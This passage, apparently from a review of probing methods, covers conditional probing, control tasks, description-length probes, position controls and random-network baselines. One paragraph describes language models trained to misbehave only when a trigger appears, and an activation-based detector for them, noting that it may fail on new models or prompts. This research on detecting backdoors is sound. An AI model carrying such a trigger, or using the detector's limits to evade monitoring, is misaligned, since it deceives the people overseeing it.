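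Unlike mutual information, the new measure requires choosing a class of probes, V, because a variable can be accessible to one class and not to another. Hewitt and colleagues treat V as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the variable, to be justified on grounds outside the theory. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) accept the same dependence for training data. They propose measuring the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract, so the same data can look structured to one observer and random to another. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play from the rules of the game and a short training algorithm. Classical measures imply that it learned almost nothing, since everything it worked out was already implicit in the rules.

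None of this shows that the network uses the information the probe extracts. Hewitt accepts this in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, because people adapt networks to new purposes and may use information that did not affect the original outputs. This is a good reason to measure accessibility, but a state whose information is accessible but unused would still fail Harding's use criterion.

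### Conditional probing

If a probe should measure only what a network makes easier to predict, researchers need a baseline. They can probe a simple representation of the input, such as the vector for each word without its context, but subtracting its score from the activation's score can understate what the activation adds. Hewitt gives the example of a sentence in which "record" appears once as a noun and once as a verb. A baseline that gives each word its most common part of speech is right for 75% of the words. If an activation encodes part of speech only where it is unusual for the word, a probe on it scores 25%. The difference is −50 points, even though the activation encodes exactly what the baseline gets wrong.

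Conditional probing gives the second probe both B and the activation. With cross-entropy as the score, the difference between the two probes estimates

I_V(A → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, A).

In the example, the two sources together are right every time, so the activation gets credit for 25 points.

Hewitt and colleagues used conditional probing to revisit a finding about ELMo, a 2018 language model with a layer of word vectors followed by two layers that take context into account. Simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits of usable part-of-speech information in the first contextual layer and 0.16 in the second, which suggested that the network was losing this information. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so about half of the apparent loss was information that the word vectors already supplied. In the larger model RoBERTa, part-of-speech information that depends on context also remained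 accessible into much deeper layers than simple subtraction had suggested. For sentiment and the names of people and places, the choice of method made no difference.

The method can also test one of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's conditions for a world model, that an equally simple map should not be able to read it directly from the input. If B is the input in a form that the probe can process, a conditional score near zero means that the activation makes no more information about the variable accessible to that class of probes. A positive score is evidence that the network's computation has made more information accessible, but training may not have contributed, since even a network with random parameters transforms its input.

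### Linear and non-linear probes

Most researchers choose linear probes, mainly because a weighted sum can compute very little by itself. *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers* (2026) gives another reason to use them on forecasting networks. The final stage of nearly all the networks it studied is linear, so a linear probe measures what that stage can read. In a language model, this reasoning applies most directly to the last layer. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments consistently find the clearest linear encodings in the middle layers, and it regards the reason as an open problem.

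Lee and Kondor offer a more formal defence. They prove that, under mild conditions, if two models with linear output stages give identical outputs, their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible linear transformation and a shift. Whether a variable counts as accessible should not depend on which of the two models a researcher is studying. A class of probes that meets this requirement and has limited capacity, meaning it forms a finite-dimensional space of functions, must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes are the degree-one case, but the proof supports quadratic probes equally well and does not establish how much computing a probe should do.

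As a probe's capacity grows, a positive result becomes weaker evidence about the network's own computation. The extreme case is "verbalizers", whole language models that read another model's activations and answer questions about them. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested them on questions such as which currency a country uses. A Llama model trained to read activations was right 64% of the time on average, and the same kind of model given only the original text also scored 64%. In another experiment, a model reconstructed the text from the activations, and answering from that reconstruction worked about as well as reading the activations directly on most of the tasks. When the verbalizer had learned facts that the other model lacked, it tended to supply them itself. Pimentel and colleagues could correctly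 say that the activations carry the information, but these scores do not show what the other model has worked out, which is what people use verbalizers to learn.

Linear probes alone can miss a variable altogether. If a network encodes a quantity as distance from a central point, in any direction, no weighted sum of the activations separates small values from large ones. Lee and colleagues cite work that found token positions encoded in concentric layers of this kind. They also list days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The circle is a counterexample to the idea that every feature is a single direction, but a linear probe can still identify the day, because a linear classifier with a separate score for each day can easily tell seven evenly spaced points on a circle apart. Claims of linearity therefore need to be precise, and Lee and colleagues want each one to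 specify the model, the layer, the feature, the data and the error it allows.

When a non-linear probe succeeds where a linear one fails, the network may have computed the variable and stored it in a non-linear form, or the probe may have computed it from simpler information in the activations. Lee and Kondor tested probes for whether a subject and verb agree in number. A linear probe scored between 0.73 and 0.76 on AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, and a probe that multiplied two weighted sums scored between 0.90 and 0.96. The multiplying probe's inputs were the scores of separate linear probes on the subject and the verb. The improvement shows that the activations contained the information needed to check agreement, but not that the network checked it, because the probe did the comparison. A full quadratic probe, with many more parameters, scored only 0.82 to 0.87 because it overfitted, so the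 largest probe is not always the strongest.

The choice of linear comparison matters too. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compares a non-linear probe with the "logit lens", a linear readout that applies the network's own output layer to an earlier activation. It treats the probe's gain in accuracy over the logit lens as a sign of non-linear encoding. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) made a similar comparison for 72 combinations of model and task. The logit lens recovered the answer in 61, a version with adjusted scales and offsets in one more, and a non-linear probe in another five. No method recovered it in the remaining five. Where only the non-linear probe succeeded, the encoding may well be non-linear. But the logit lens uses only the directions that the output layer reads, and a linear probe trained on the activations might have recovered the same answers along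 other directions.

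## Control tasks and the dispute over selective probes

Even a linear probe might work out an answer itself if it has enough parameters and training examples. If a layer's activations reveal which word the network is processing, a probe could learn a dictionary in which "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb. It would then score well on part of speech even if the network did nothing with grammar. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure how much of such a dictionary a probe can learn.

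### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang gave the probe a second task with the same inputs and the same set of labels, but assigned the labels at random. For part of speech, they drew one of 45 labels for each distinct word in the vocabulary, with the same frequencies as in the real data, and each word kept its label wherever it appeared. If "run" was assigned "adjective", it counted as an adjective in both "they run" and "a long run".

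A control task assigns each word a random label. The network cannot have learned these labels, because Hewitt and Liang invented them after the network was trained. A probe can predict them only by recognising the word and remembering its label, so it has to guess for any word missing from its own training data. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

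Hewitt and Liang trained several probes on ELMo's first contextual layer, using about 40,000 sentences. Some probes had a hidden layer, a set of intermediate numbers that the probe computes before it outputs a label.

| Probe | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

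The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one could also memorise arbitrary labels for most words. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 12.2 on the control task, so it hardly needed the extra capacity for part of speech. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by randomly switching off some of their units during training, reduced the large probe's selectivity to 4.1. The linear probe learned random labels well enough to get 71.2% of the words right, although researchers often assume that linear probes are too simple to learn a task themselves.

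Selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the first contextual layer and 96.6% on the second, which suggests that the first encodes part of speech slightly better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0, because control accuracy fell by 6.0 points between the layers while real accuracy fell by only 0.6. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the word vectors that ELMo starts from. A probe can use a word's identity to predict its part of speech, which may explain the first layer's small lead in accuracy.

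This is a good reason not to read much into a difference of 0.6 points. It doesn't show that the second layer encodes part of speech better, since a layer can become more selective by encoding less information about word identity. Conditional probing, which also gives the probe the word vectors, reduced the first layer's lead but did not reverse it.

### From selectivity to encoding

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, high selectivity indicates that a probe succeeds because the activations genuinely encode the property. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises:

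1. The probe predicts the property well from activations outside its training data.
2. The same kind of probe does much worse on random labels.
3. Accuracy on random labels measures what the probe can contribute by itself.
4. The rest of the probe's success comes from information about the property, and not about something that usually accompanies it.
5. The difference between the two accuracies is large enough to matter.

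Anyone can check the first two by training the probes. But a low score on random labels means little unless the probe could have scored high. In Hewitt and Liang's task it could have, because most words in the test sentences also occurred in training.

Some later controls lack this feature. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained probes on 13 language models to predict a three-way label for the state of the evidence, with accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91. Shuffling the labels across examples reduced average accuracy to 0.332, almost exactly chance. But a shuffled label carries no information about any example outside the training set, so even a much larger probe would have done no better. The check can therefore reveal some experimental mistakes, but it can't measure a probe's capacity to memorise.

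Holding out whole words is often a simpler safeguard. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) probed language models for how many times a letter occurs in a word, and tested the probes only on words and tokens absent from their training data. Accuracy was above 80% in most layers. The probes can't have achieved this by memorizing a label for each word, and a control task would add nothing, because no probe can predict random labels for unseen words.

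Subtracting a control score in such cases can give meaningless results. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict the frequency of words and word sequences. They scored the probes by R², which has a maximum of 1 and is negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average. The test sequences were all new to the probes, so the control scores were negative, and subtracting them made selectivity higher than the real score, and above 1 in some tasks.

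### What control accuracy measures

Hewitt and Liang say that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". But a probe can assign a label to a word only if it can identify the word from the activation. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran probes of the same design on GPT-2 and on a copy of GPT-2 with random parameters. The linear probe's control accuracy was 48.75% on GPT-2 and 35.76% on the random copy, and a larger non-linear probe's was 69.58% and 45.71%. Control accuracy must therefore depend on the activations as well as the probe.

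They also tested a method that has no separate probe. It trains a short series of vectors, which GPT-2 processes before the sentence, so that GPT-2 itself produces the label. This method scored 94.28% on part of speech and 74.48% on the control task, which made it the least selective of the three. But on the random copy of GPT-2 it scored only 13.14% on part of speech, barely above the 12.58% from always choosing the most common label. The linear probe scored 38.84% there and the non-linear one 47.89%. The new method therefore appears the most likely of the three to learn the task by itself if judged by the control task, but the least likely if judged by the random copy. This may be because the method can use GPT-2's own ability to associate words with labels, which would raise its control accuracy without showing that it learns part of speech by itself.

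If words are very easy to recognise, selectivity can be negative for a property that the activations carry. Wang and colleagues probed two Pythia language models at 19 points in their training. Two of the variables were a word's distance from the word it grammatically depends on, and its depth in the sentence's grammatical structure. Selectivity was negative for both throughout, but rose steadily as the models trained. Wang and colleagues attribute the negative values to the control task being easier than the real one, because a linear probe can easily read a word's identity, whereas distance and depth depend more on the rest of the sentence.

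Control accuracy can also understate what a probe contributes, because memorising is only one way to learn a task. Suppose a layer encoded only the spelling of each word. Many English adverbs end in "-ly", so a linear probe could learn a single weight for the ending and correctly label many adverbs, including ones it had never seen. In the control task these adverbs have unrelated labels, so the probe would have to memorise each word separately. The probe would be selective even though the layer had computed nothing about grammar.

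Something similar may happen with real probes. Hewitt and Liang found that their large probe often mislabelled "Systems" in names like "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake their linear probe made less often. They suspect that the large probe detected the plural ending and the name separately and combined them. A control task can't detect this kind of computation, because its random labels can't be predicted by combining such features.

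### Confounded probes

Unlike a random label, a real property is usually related to other things in the data. Cars tend to appear on roads, so a probe trained to detect cars may learn to detect roads. Such a probe is confounded, meaning that its success depends partly on a variable that merely accompanies its target.

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes on the activations of ResNet50, an image classifier, to detect 148 kinds of object. They trained each probe on 50 images with the object and 50 without it. The probes' average accuracy on new images was 81%, where chance was 50%.

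Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then trained a second set of probes to detect the ordinary probes' false positives. For horses, they ran the ordinary probe on more images without horses and kept 50 that it mistakenly classified as containing a horse. The second probe learned to distinguish these 50 from other images without horses, so none of its training images contained a horse. When tested on the real objects, the second probes had an average accuracy of 74%.

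A control task would not have exposed them. If every image had a random label, neither horses nor their usual surroundings would predict the labels of new images, so accuracy would be about 50%. Selectivity would be about 31 points for the ordinary probes and 24 for those trained without images of their object.

The two sets of probes also used similar directions in the activations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (identical directions have a similarity of 1, and perpendicular ones 0). By comparison, the ordinary probes for sinks and toilets had a similarity of 0.44. Images generated to excite the ordinary car probe contained road and vegetation. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that a significant part of ordinary probes' accuracy comes from such correlations.

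The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because the images for the second probe were selected using the ordinary probe. If the ordinary probe's mistakes included cows, which share real features with horses, this selection would make the two directions more alike. The ordinary probes had also learned something about their objects. Moving activations in the "dog" direction raised ResNet50's predictions for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for most other classes. Still, the 74% is enough to show that neither accuracy nor selectivity can identify which of several correlated variables a probe has found.

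A better test uses cases in which one variable is present without the other, such as cars in a showroom and empty roads. Levinstein and Herrmann used negated statements in this way to test probes for truth. Where such cases are hard to find, researchers can at least measure how well a suspected shortcut performs without the network. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a separate classifier on short runs of characters from the text and compares it with the probe. If the classifier does equally well, the wording is enough to explain the probe's success. If it does worse, the probe has access to something more, but that could still be a correlate that takes more computation.

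### The missing threshold

Hewitt and Liang don't say how selective a probe has to be, and they chose the settings of their more selective probes by hand. In their results, selectivity varied from 4.5 to 26.0 across probes on the same activations. The layer encoded the same information throughout, so a fixed threshold would lead to different conclusions about it depending on the probe.

*Cosine Misleads* (2026) probed vision-language models for their answers to multiple-choice questions. At one position, selectivity was above 25 points, which the paper takes to show that the result was not an artefact of the kind of probe. At another, it was below 10, which the paper considers consistent with that position containing no information about the answer. By that standard, the large probe's selectivity of 4.5 would suggest that ELMo's first layer contains no information about part of speech, although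 a linear probe on the same layer indicates that it does.

Selectivity near or below zero is still a useful warning about a score. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested whether non-linear probes could predict an object's colour, and counted a probe as correct if the right word was among its top ten guesses. In one Llama model the probe succeeded 82% of the time, but a control probe succeeded 88% of the time. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by listing colours without using any information about the object. Because of the control, the paper correctly did not count the probes as successful in any of the six models. But top-ten accuracy could hardly have distinguished a probe that had found the object's colour from one that just listed colours, so the result is weak evidence that the information was absent.

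### Description length

Another approach is to measure how much a probe has to learn in order to reach its accuracy. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) do this by calculating how many bits it would take to send the labels to someone who already has the activations.

Sending a label takes as many bits as the trained probe's loss on it, provided the sender and the receiver both have the probe. The receiver doesn't have it, so the total must also include the bits needed to describe the probe, and a probe that has memorised thousands of words takes many bits to describe.

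The online code includes this cost without sending the probe. The sender transmits a first block of t₁ labels without a model, at log₂ K bits each if there are K possible labels. Both sides then train identical probes on this block, and the sender uses the probe to encode the next block. They retrain on all the labels sent so far, encode another block, and continue until the receiver has everything. The code length is

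L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(block i + 1),

where pᵢ(block i + 1) is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to all the labels in the next one.

For example, suppose there are 800 yes/no labels, in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The first block takes 100 bits to encode. If the variable is easy to read, the probe's average loss on the later blocks might be 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 bits per label, for a total of 100 + 30 + 40 + 80 = 250 bits. A probe that has to memorise might lose 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 bits per label, for a total of 100 + 90 + 120 + 80 = 390 bits. Both probes end with the same loss, but the second has a longer code because it needs far more examples to get there.

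Voita and Titov also use a variational code, whose length directly includes the bits needed to describe the probe. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a probability distribution α over the probe's weights, and training produces a new distribution β. The code length is KL(β‖α), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, plus the expected loss in bits. A weight adds few bits to the KL term if its exact value doesn't matter, so the term is larger for a probe that needs many precise weights.

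They repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. The table gives their results with the online code.

| ELMo layer | Real accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Real code (kilobits) | Control code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

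On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate with random labels than with real ones, so its selectivity was negative. This makes sense because a word's random label never changes, whereas its part of speech can depend on context that the word vector lacks. But the random labels took 75% more bits to send, because the probe had to learn them word by word. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. The real labels took fewer bits than the random ones in all ten, but the probe was more accurate on the real labels in only two.

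The control code gets longer in the deeper layers, which supports Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that words become harder to recognise there. But the code for the real labels is shortest at the first contextual layer, and the variational code gives the same result. Description length and conditional probing both rank the first layer slightly above the second, so the second layer's higher selectivity probably reflects word identity rather than part of speech.

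Description length depends on the kind of probe and, for the online code, on how the sender divides the data. It also can't identify a confounded probe, such as one trained to detect cars that detects roads instead, because roads may be just as easy to read from an activation. And it is irrelevant to anyone who, like Pimentel and colleagues, wants to estimate mutual information and so prefers the strongest probe, regardless of the effort involved.

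### Controls for position

Controls are most informative when researchers design them around a particular shortcut, and recent ones often concern something other than words. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two language models solve problems by writing out their reasoning, and saved the activations for every token the models wrote. They then copied each activation into a run in which the same model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the activation "recovering" if the answer was now correct and "failed" if it was not.

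Linear probes could predict this label on new questions, with an average AUROC over 25 tasks of 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B. But activations from early in the reasoning are more often labeled as recovering than later ones, so a probe could beat chance just by detecting how far the reasoning had progressed.

Mehrafarin and Konstas used two controls. In one, they applied Hewitt and Liang's method to positions instead of words, giving each position a random label that stayed the same for all questions in the task. The control probes reached an average AUROC of 0.615 for Llama and 0.599 for Qwen.

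The other control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. If 30% of the activations at the twelfth token are labelled as recovering, 30% still are after the shuffle, but the labels no longer match the right questions. A probe can then do well only by learning each position's success rate. The control probes averaged 0.552 for Llama and 0.532 for Qwen, which left mean selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263. This is good evidence that the original probes distinguish between activations at the same position.

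*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies the same logic to small networks that track a changing state, such as whether a running count is odd or even. It shuffles labels between sequences, keeping each sequence's labels together, so every position keeps its usual mix of labels. On the odd-or-even task, real probes scored at least 0.9997, while control probes averaged between 0.498 and 0.502, about the 0.5 expected from knowing only the position.

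In Mehrafarin and Konstas's study, selectivity against the shuffled labels was positive for all 50 combinations of model and task, but a probe can have positive selectivity and still perform barely above chance. For Qwen on questions about causal judgement, selectivity was 0.042 and the real probe's AUROC was 0.524.

The control also fails to rule out a shortcut based on question difficulty. Most of the activations from an easy question may be recovering, so a probe that recognised easy questions could do well on the real labels. Shuffling labels between questions would remove this advantage, so the probe would appear selective even if it couldn't distinguish a recovering activation from a failed one within the same chain of reasoning. A control that shuffled the labels within each question could test for this.

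### What a selective probe supports

Hewitt and Liang's linear result justifies saying that part of speech is linearly decodable from ELMo's first layer, and that a linear probe could not have reached 97.2% by memorising an arbitrary label for each word. The probe may combine word identity with grammatical information for the same word, and subtracting one accuracy from the other doesn't separate the two. The 26-point difference therefore doesn't show that the layer encodes part of speech for 26% of words, or that the probe memorised the other 71.2%.

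For some purposes, decodability is enough. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a 2024 study of language models trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. Researchers compared activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous, and used the difference as a detector. It identified the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, although the examples used to build it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. Such a detector is useful whether its direction represents an intention to misbehave or something reliably correlated with one. But if the direction is only a correlate, the detector may fail on a new model or a new kind of prompt where the correlation no longer holds, and high selectivity on the original data does not rule this out.

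To show that the network represents the variable, the researcher also has to rule out that the probe is detecting a likely correlate instead, which requires new data more than a better probe. Even then, the probe may have succeeded without using anything the network learned in training, and later layers may not use the information.

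## Learned by the network, or there already

A probe can sometimes read a variable from an untrained network, because the input may contain the variable in such a plain form that almost any layers would preserve it. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple map can read it straight from the input. Let f₁ compute the activations and g read the variable from them. The model is learned if no function h of the input, from a class comparable to g's, satisfies h = g ∘ f₁. If g is linear, for instance, the researcher has to rule out linear maps from the input.

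Their condition for an "emergent" world model does the same for the output. If f₂ maps the activations to the output, no h from a comparable class may satisfy h ∘ f₂ = g. When a network's task is to rate the sentiment of a text, finding sentiment in its middle layers is unsurprising, because the task more or less forces it to be there. Other researchers call a property emergent when it appears suddenly during training, but Li and colleagues don't use the word in that sense.

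With linear maps, neither of the main candidates in the two-machine example is both learned and emergent. If we code each "a" as +1 and each "b" as −1, the count difference d is the sum of the inputs, so it is not learned. The probability of machine A is not a linear function of the letters once a string has three or more of them, so it can count as learned. But the probability that the next letter is "a" equals 0.1 plus 0.8 times the probability of machine A. A linear map can therefore recover the probability of machine A from the output, so that probability is not emergent.

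This does not settle what the network represents. Li and colleagues use the conditions to screen out trivial findings, but a network can compute its prediction entirely from a state that fails them. Researchers who want a less trivial case can choose data that provides one. For example, Shai and colleagues used a process in which different distributions over the hidden states led to the same next-token prediction, so no map from that prediction, however complex, could recover the distribution.

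Inputs can also contain more information than they seem to. Suppose a network receives only the angle of a swinging pendulum at successive moments, and a researcher finds the pendulum's full state, its angle and speed, in the activations. Li and colleagues cite a theorem by Takens, which implies that under mild conditions 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity are enough to reconstruct an n-dimensional state. The pendulum's state has two dimensions, so five angles are enough, and the network may have done little more than copy its input.

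### What word statistics already contain

Li and colleagues' main example is word co-occurrence, or how often each pair of words appears close together in text. Word2vec and GloVe, two methods from the 2010s, turn these counts into one fixed vector per word. In these vectors, one direction may correspond to gender and another to the relation between a country and its capital. A simple compression of the co-occurrence counts gives vectors nearly as good as GloVe's, so training may contribute less to this structure than it appears to. The compression matters because raw counts have one dimension for every word in the vocabulary, enough for a linear map to fit almost anything.

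*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) models how co-occurrence counts come to contain a gender direction. In the model, each word has attributes, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not, and each attribute affects the word's neighbours independently. The word "she", for example, is more likely to appear near "queen" than near "king" by some factor, and more likely to appear near "woman" than near "man" by the same factor. Every other word also has a single factor for both pairs, so the logarithms of these probabilities differ in the same way for both pairs, and this shared difference is the gender direction.

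For months, years and places, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the assumption that how often two such words occur together depends only on their individual frequencies and the distance between them:

P(i, j) = P(i) × P(j) × C(distance from i to j).

The distance between two months is the number of months between them, going the shorter way round the year. Karkada and colleagues prove that the word vectors must then vary as sines and cosines of the position in the year, and the longest of these waves puts the twelve months on a circle. Years in history lie along a curve from which a linear probe can recover the date. The predictions closely matched both word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the activations of language models. The months kept their arrangement even when the researchers deleted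 every sentence that mentioned more than one month. Their explanation is that the time of year also affects many other words, and those words still carry the pattern.

On this account, word statistics have their shape because a latent variable helped to produce them, so it would be wrong to treat "only word statistics" as the opposite of "a latent variable". The statistics don't show whether a language model adds anything.

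In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested this on data from Gurnee and Tegmark, who reported in 2023 that linear probes could predict the coordinates of places and the dates of historical figures from the activations of Llama-2 models. Barenholtz trained linear probes on three kinds of vector for the same names: the average of the GloVe vectors for the words in the name, the Wikipedia2Vec vector for the Wikipedia article about that place or person, and the activation of Llama-2-7B. The first two don't involve a network that processes the name.

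| Vector | Places: R² (latitude / longitude) | Places: median error (km) | Year of death: R² | Year of death: median error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe average | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

High scores on this task don't require a detailed map, because guessing the average position for each place's country would give an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions had a correlation of only 0.36 with the true latitudes. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the probe's training data and tested the probe on that continent, every kind of vector did worse overall than guessing the average.

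Barenholtz concludes only that decoding can't establish that language models have a model of the world, not that they lack one. Llama-2 did contribute something. Its median error for places was less than a third of that for the article vectors, and it had to identify each place from its name, while each article vector belongs to a place already identified.

The claim that the coordinates were "there already" also has a complication, because a language model's input is a list of tokens and not a table of co-occurrence counts. A linear function of the tokens could do little to predict the coordinates of a name made of unfamiliar ones. The model must have learned the co-occurrence statistics during training, so the coordinates probably are learned in the literal sense of Li and colleagues' condition. Barenholtz's results count against the stronger claim that the model learned a map in addition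 to learning which words tend to appear around which names.

### A language whose commands mean something else

To find out whether a latent variable in the training data shaped what a network encodes, one could train a second network on data from a different process and compare the two. Jin and Rinard worked out when a second probe can replace the second network. They tested this on their 350-million-parameter model of robot programs, which was trained without the intermediate grids. They probed it for the robot's state after each command, meaning its position, its direction and whether it was facing a rock.

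Every training program had six to ten commands. In a test program with twelve commands, the grid after the seventh is an intermediate state, but training programs with exactly seven commands ended in such grids. The training data therefore determine what that grid must be, so Jin and Rinard call the outcome "bound". Grids after one to five commands, or after eleven or more, never appeared as final states in training. A different interpretation of the commands could give different grids at those points and still fit every training example, so these outcomes are "free".

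The starting grid and the commands determine every later grid, so a good enough probe could run the program itself. Jin and Rinard identify three ways the true rules of the language affect a probe's score. The rules shaped the model's training text, and they supplied both the labels used to train the probe and the labels used to test it. Only the effect that comes through the training text is evidence about the model.

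To isolate the model's contribution, Jin and Rinard invented a language with the same commands but different meanings. "Turn right" makes the robot turn left, "turn left" makes it move forward, and "move" makes it turn right. They kept the original model and trained new probes to predict where the robot would be under these rules. In the test programs, they replaced the final grid with a second copy of the starting one, because the real final grid would have revealed what the commands do. A probe that runs programs by itself should do about equally well with either language. If probes do better with the original meanings, the difference should come from the model.

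They make this precise with a proposition. Let M be the true process and M′ the altered one, and let acc(T, L) be the probe's expected accuracy when the model trained on text from process T and the labels come from process L. The effect of the model's training is acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M), which would take a second model to measure. The difference acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′) takes only a second probe. M′ is a valid baseline for M if

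acc(M′, M′) ≥ acc(M, M) and acc(M, M′) ≥ acc(M′, M).

By the right-hand inequality, subtracting acc(M, M′) leaves no more than subtracting acc(M′, M) would:

acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′) ≤ acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M).

If the easily measured difference is positive, the effect of training must be positive too. The left-hand inequality extends the result to the reverse case, in which the model trains on M′ and the baseline is M. Jin and Rinard argue that their altered language meets both conditions because command names are arbitrary, so neither version should be harder for a language model to learn.

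The corrected scores in the table are the raw scores minus the scores on the altered language. All figures are approximate.

| Outcomes | Probe | Raw accuracy (%) | Corrected score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | One hidden layer | 52 | 4 |
| Free | Two hidden layers | 58 | 7 |
| Bound | One hidden layer | 48 | 12 |
| Bound | Two hidden layers | 51 | 15 |

The raw scores are higher for the free outcomes than for the bound ones, but the reverse is true of the corrected scores. A likely reason is that the free outcomes include the first five grids, which a probe can work out from the starting state and a few commands under either set of rules. The corrected scores are lower bounds, so where the score is 4, training may have contributed more than 4 points. They were also positive when Jin and Rinard trained the probe on bound outcomes and tested it on free ones, which suggests that the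 model's way of encoding states extends to ones that the data do not fix.

Another baseline, which swapped only "turn left" and "turn right", gave corrected scores that were just noise around zero. Under those rules the robot usually ends up at the mirror image of its true position, so the labels are very similar, and the mirrored position is easy to predict from activations that encode the true one. Jin and Rinard do not count this result against their hypothesis, because a lower bound of zero is compatible with a large effect, and they say that one positive result from a valid baseline is enough. That is right in principle, although trying many baselines could produce a few small positive differences by chance. Here a third baseline, which swapped "move" and "turn left", gave nearly the same results as the main one.

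The method works only if the alternative process would have produced different text, because otherwise no model could learn to distinguish the two processes. Jin and Rinard acknowledge that some variables may have no such alternative. They give the example of part of speech, since it is hard to say what text would look like if "dog" were an adverb. A control task can still assign "dog" a random label, but that label has no part in any process that could have generated the text.

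### Random networks as a null hypothesis

When nobody can specify an alternative process, researchers can compare the trained network with an untrained one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends doing this routinely. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis did not correct for the large number of comparisons, so it found brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

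The proposed test runs the whole analysis on the real network and on B randomised versions of it. If the real network's score is T, which might be a probe's accuracy, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

With 20 randomised networks the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The meaning of the result depends on what the researcher randomises. Replacing all the weights with random ones leaves only the contributions of the architecture and the input. Keeping the trained word embeddings, the vectors the network starts from, and randomising the layers above them shows what those layers add. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers, or use versions of the network from partway through training. Shuffling the labels gives an ordinary permutation test, which leaves the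 network unchanged. A random rotation of the activations scrambles the individual neurons but preserves all the information, so it can test a claim about one neuron. It is of little use for testing a linear probe, because the probe's weights can be rotated to match.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomised networks for each. On film reviews, probes at every layer of BERT predicted sentiment better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on random networks. For part of speech, only probes at the middle layers passed the test. In the third task, probes predicted the coordinates of places from a small Pythia model. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 after random layers. By the end of the network, probes on the trained layers did slightly but reliably better than probes on the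 random ones.

A more extreme case is a network that had learned to build drug-like molecules step by step, studied in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (A S, Ranasinghe and Tam, 2025). Linear probes predicted eleven chemical properties from its activations, several of them almost perfectly, and probes with shuffled labels performed at chance. But probes on an untrained network with the same architecture did nearly as well on every property. For drug-likeness, R² was 0.586 for the trained network and 0.581 for the untrained one. Shuffling the labels could not have revealed this, because it does not test whether the information came from training.

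Methods other than probes also have this problem. Some causal methods can find a proposed algorithm in a random network if the alignment map is flexible enough, and random networks also contain features that look interpretable. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few features out of a very large set. To score a feature, they have a language model describe it from texts that activate it. A language model then uses the description to judge which tokens in other examples activate the feature.

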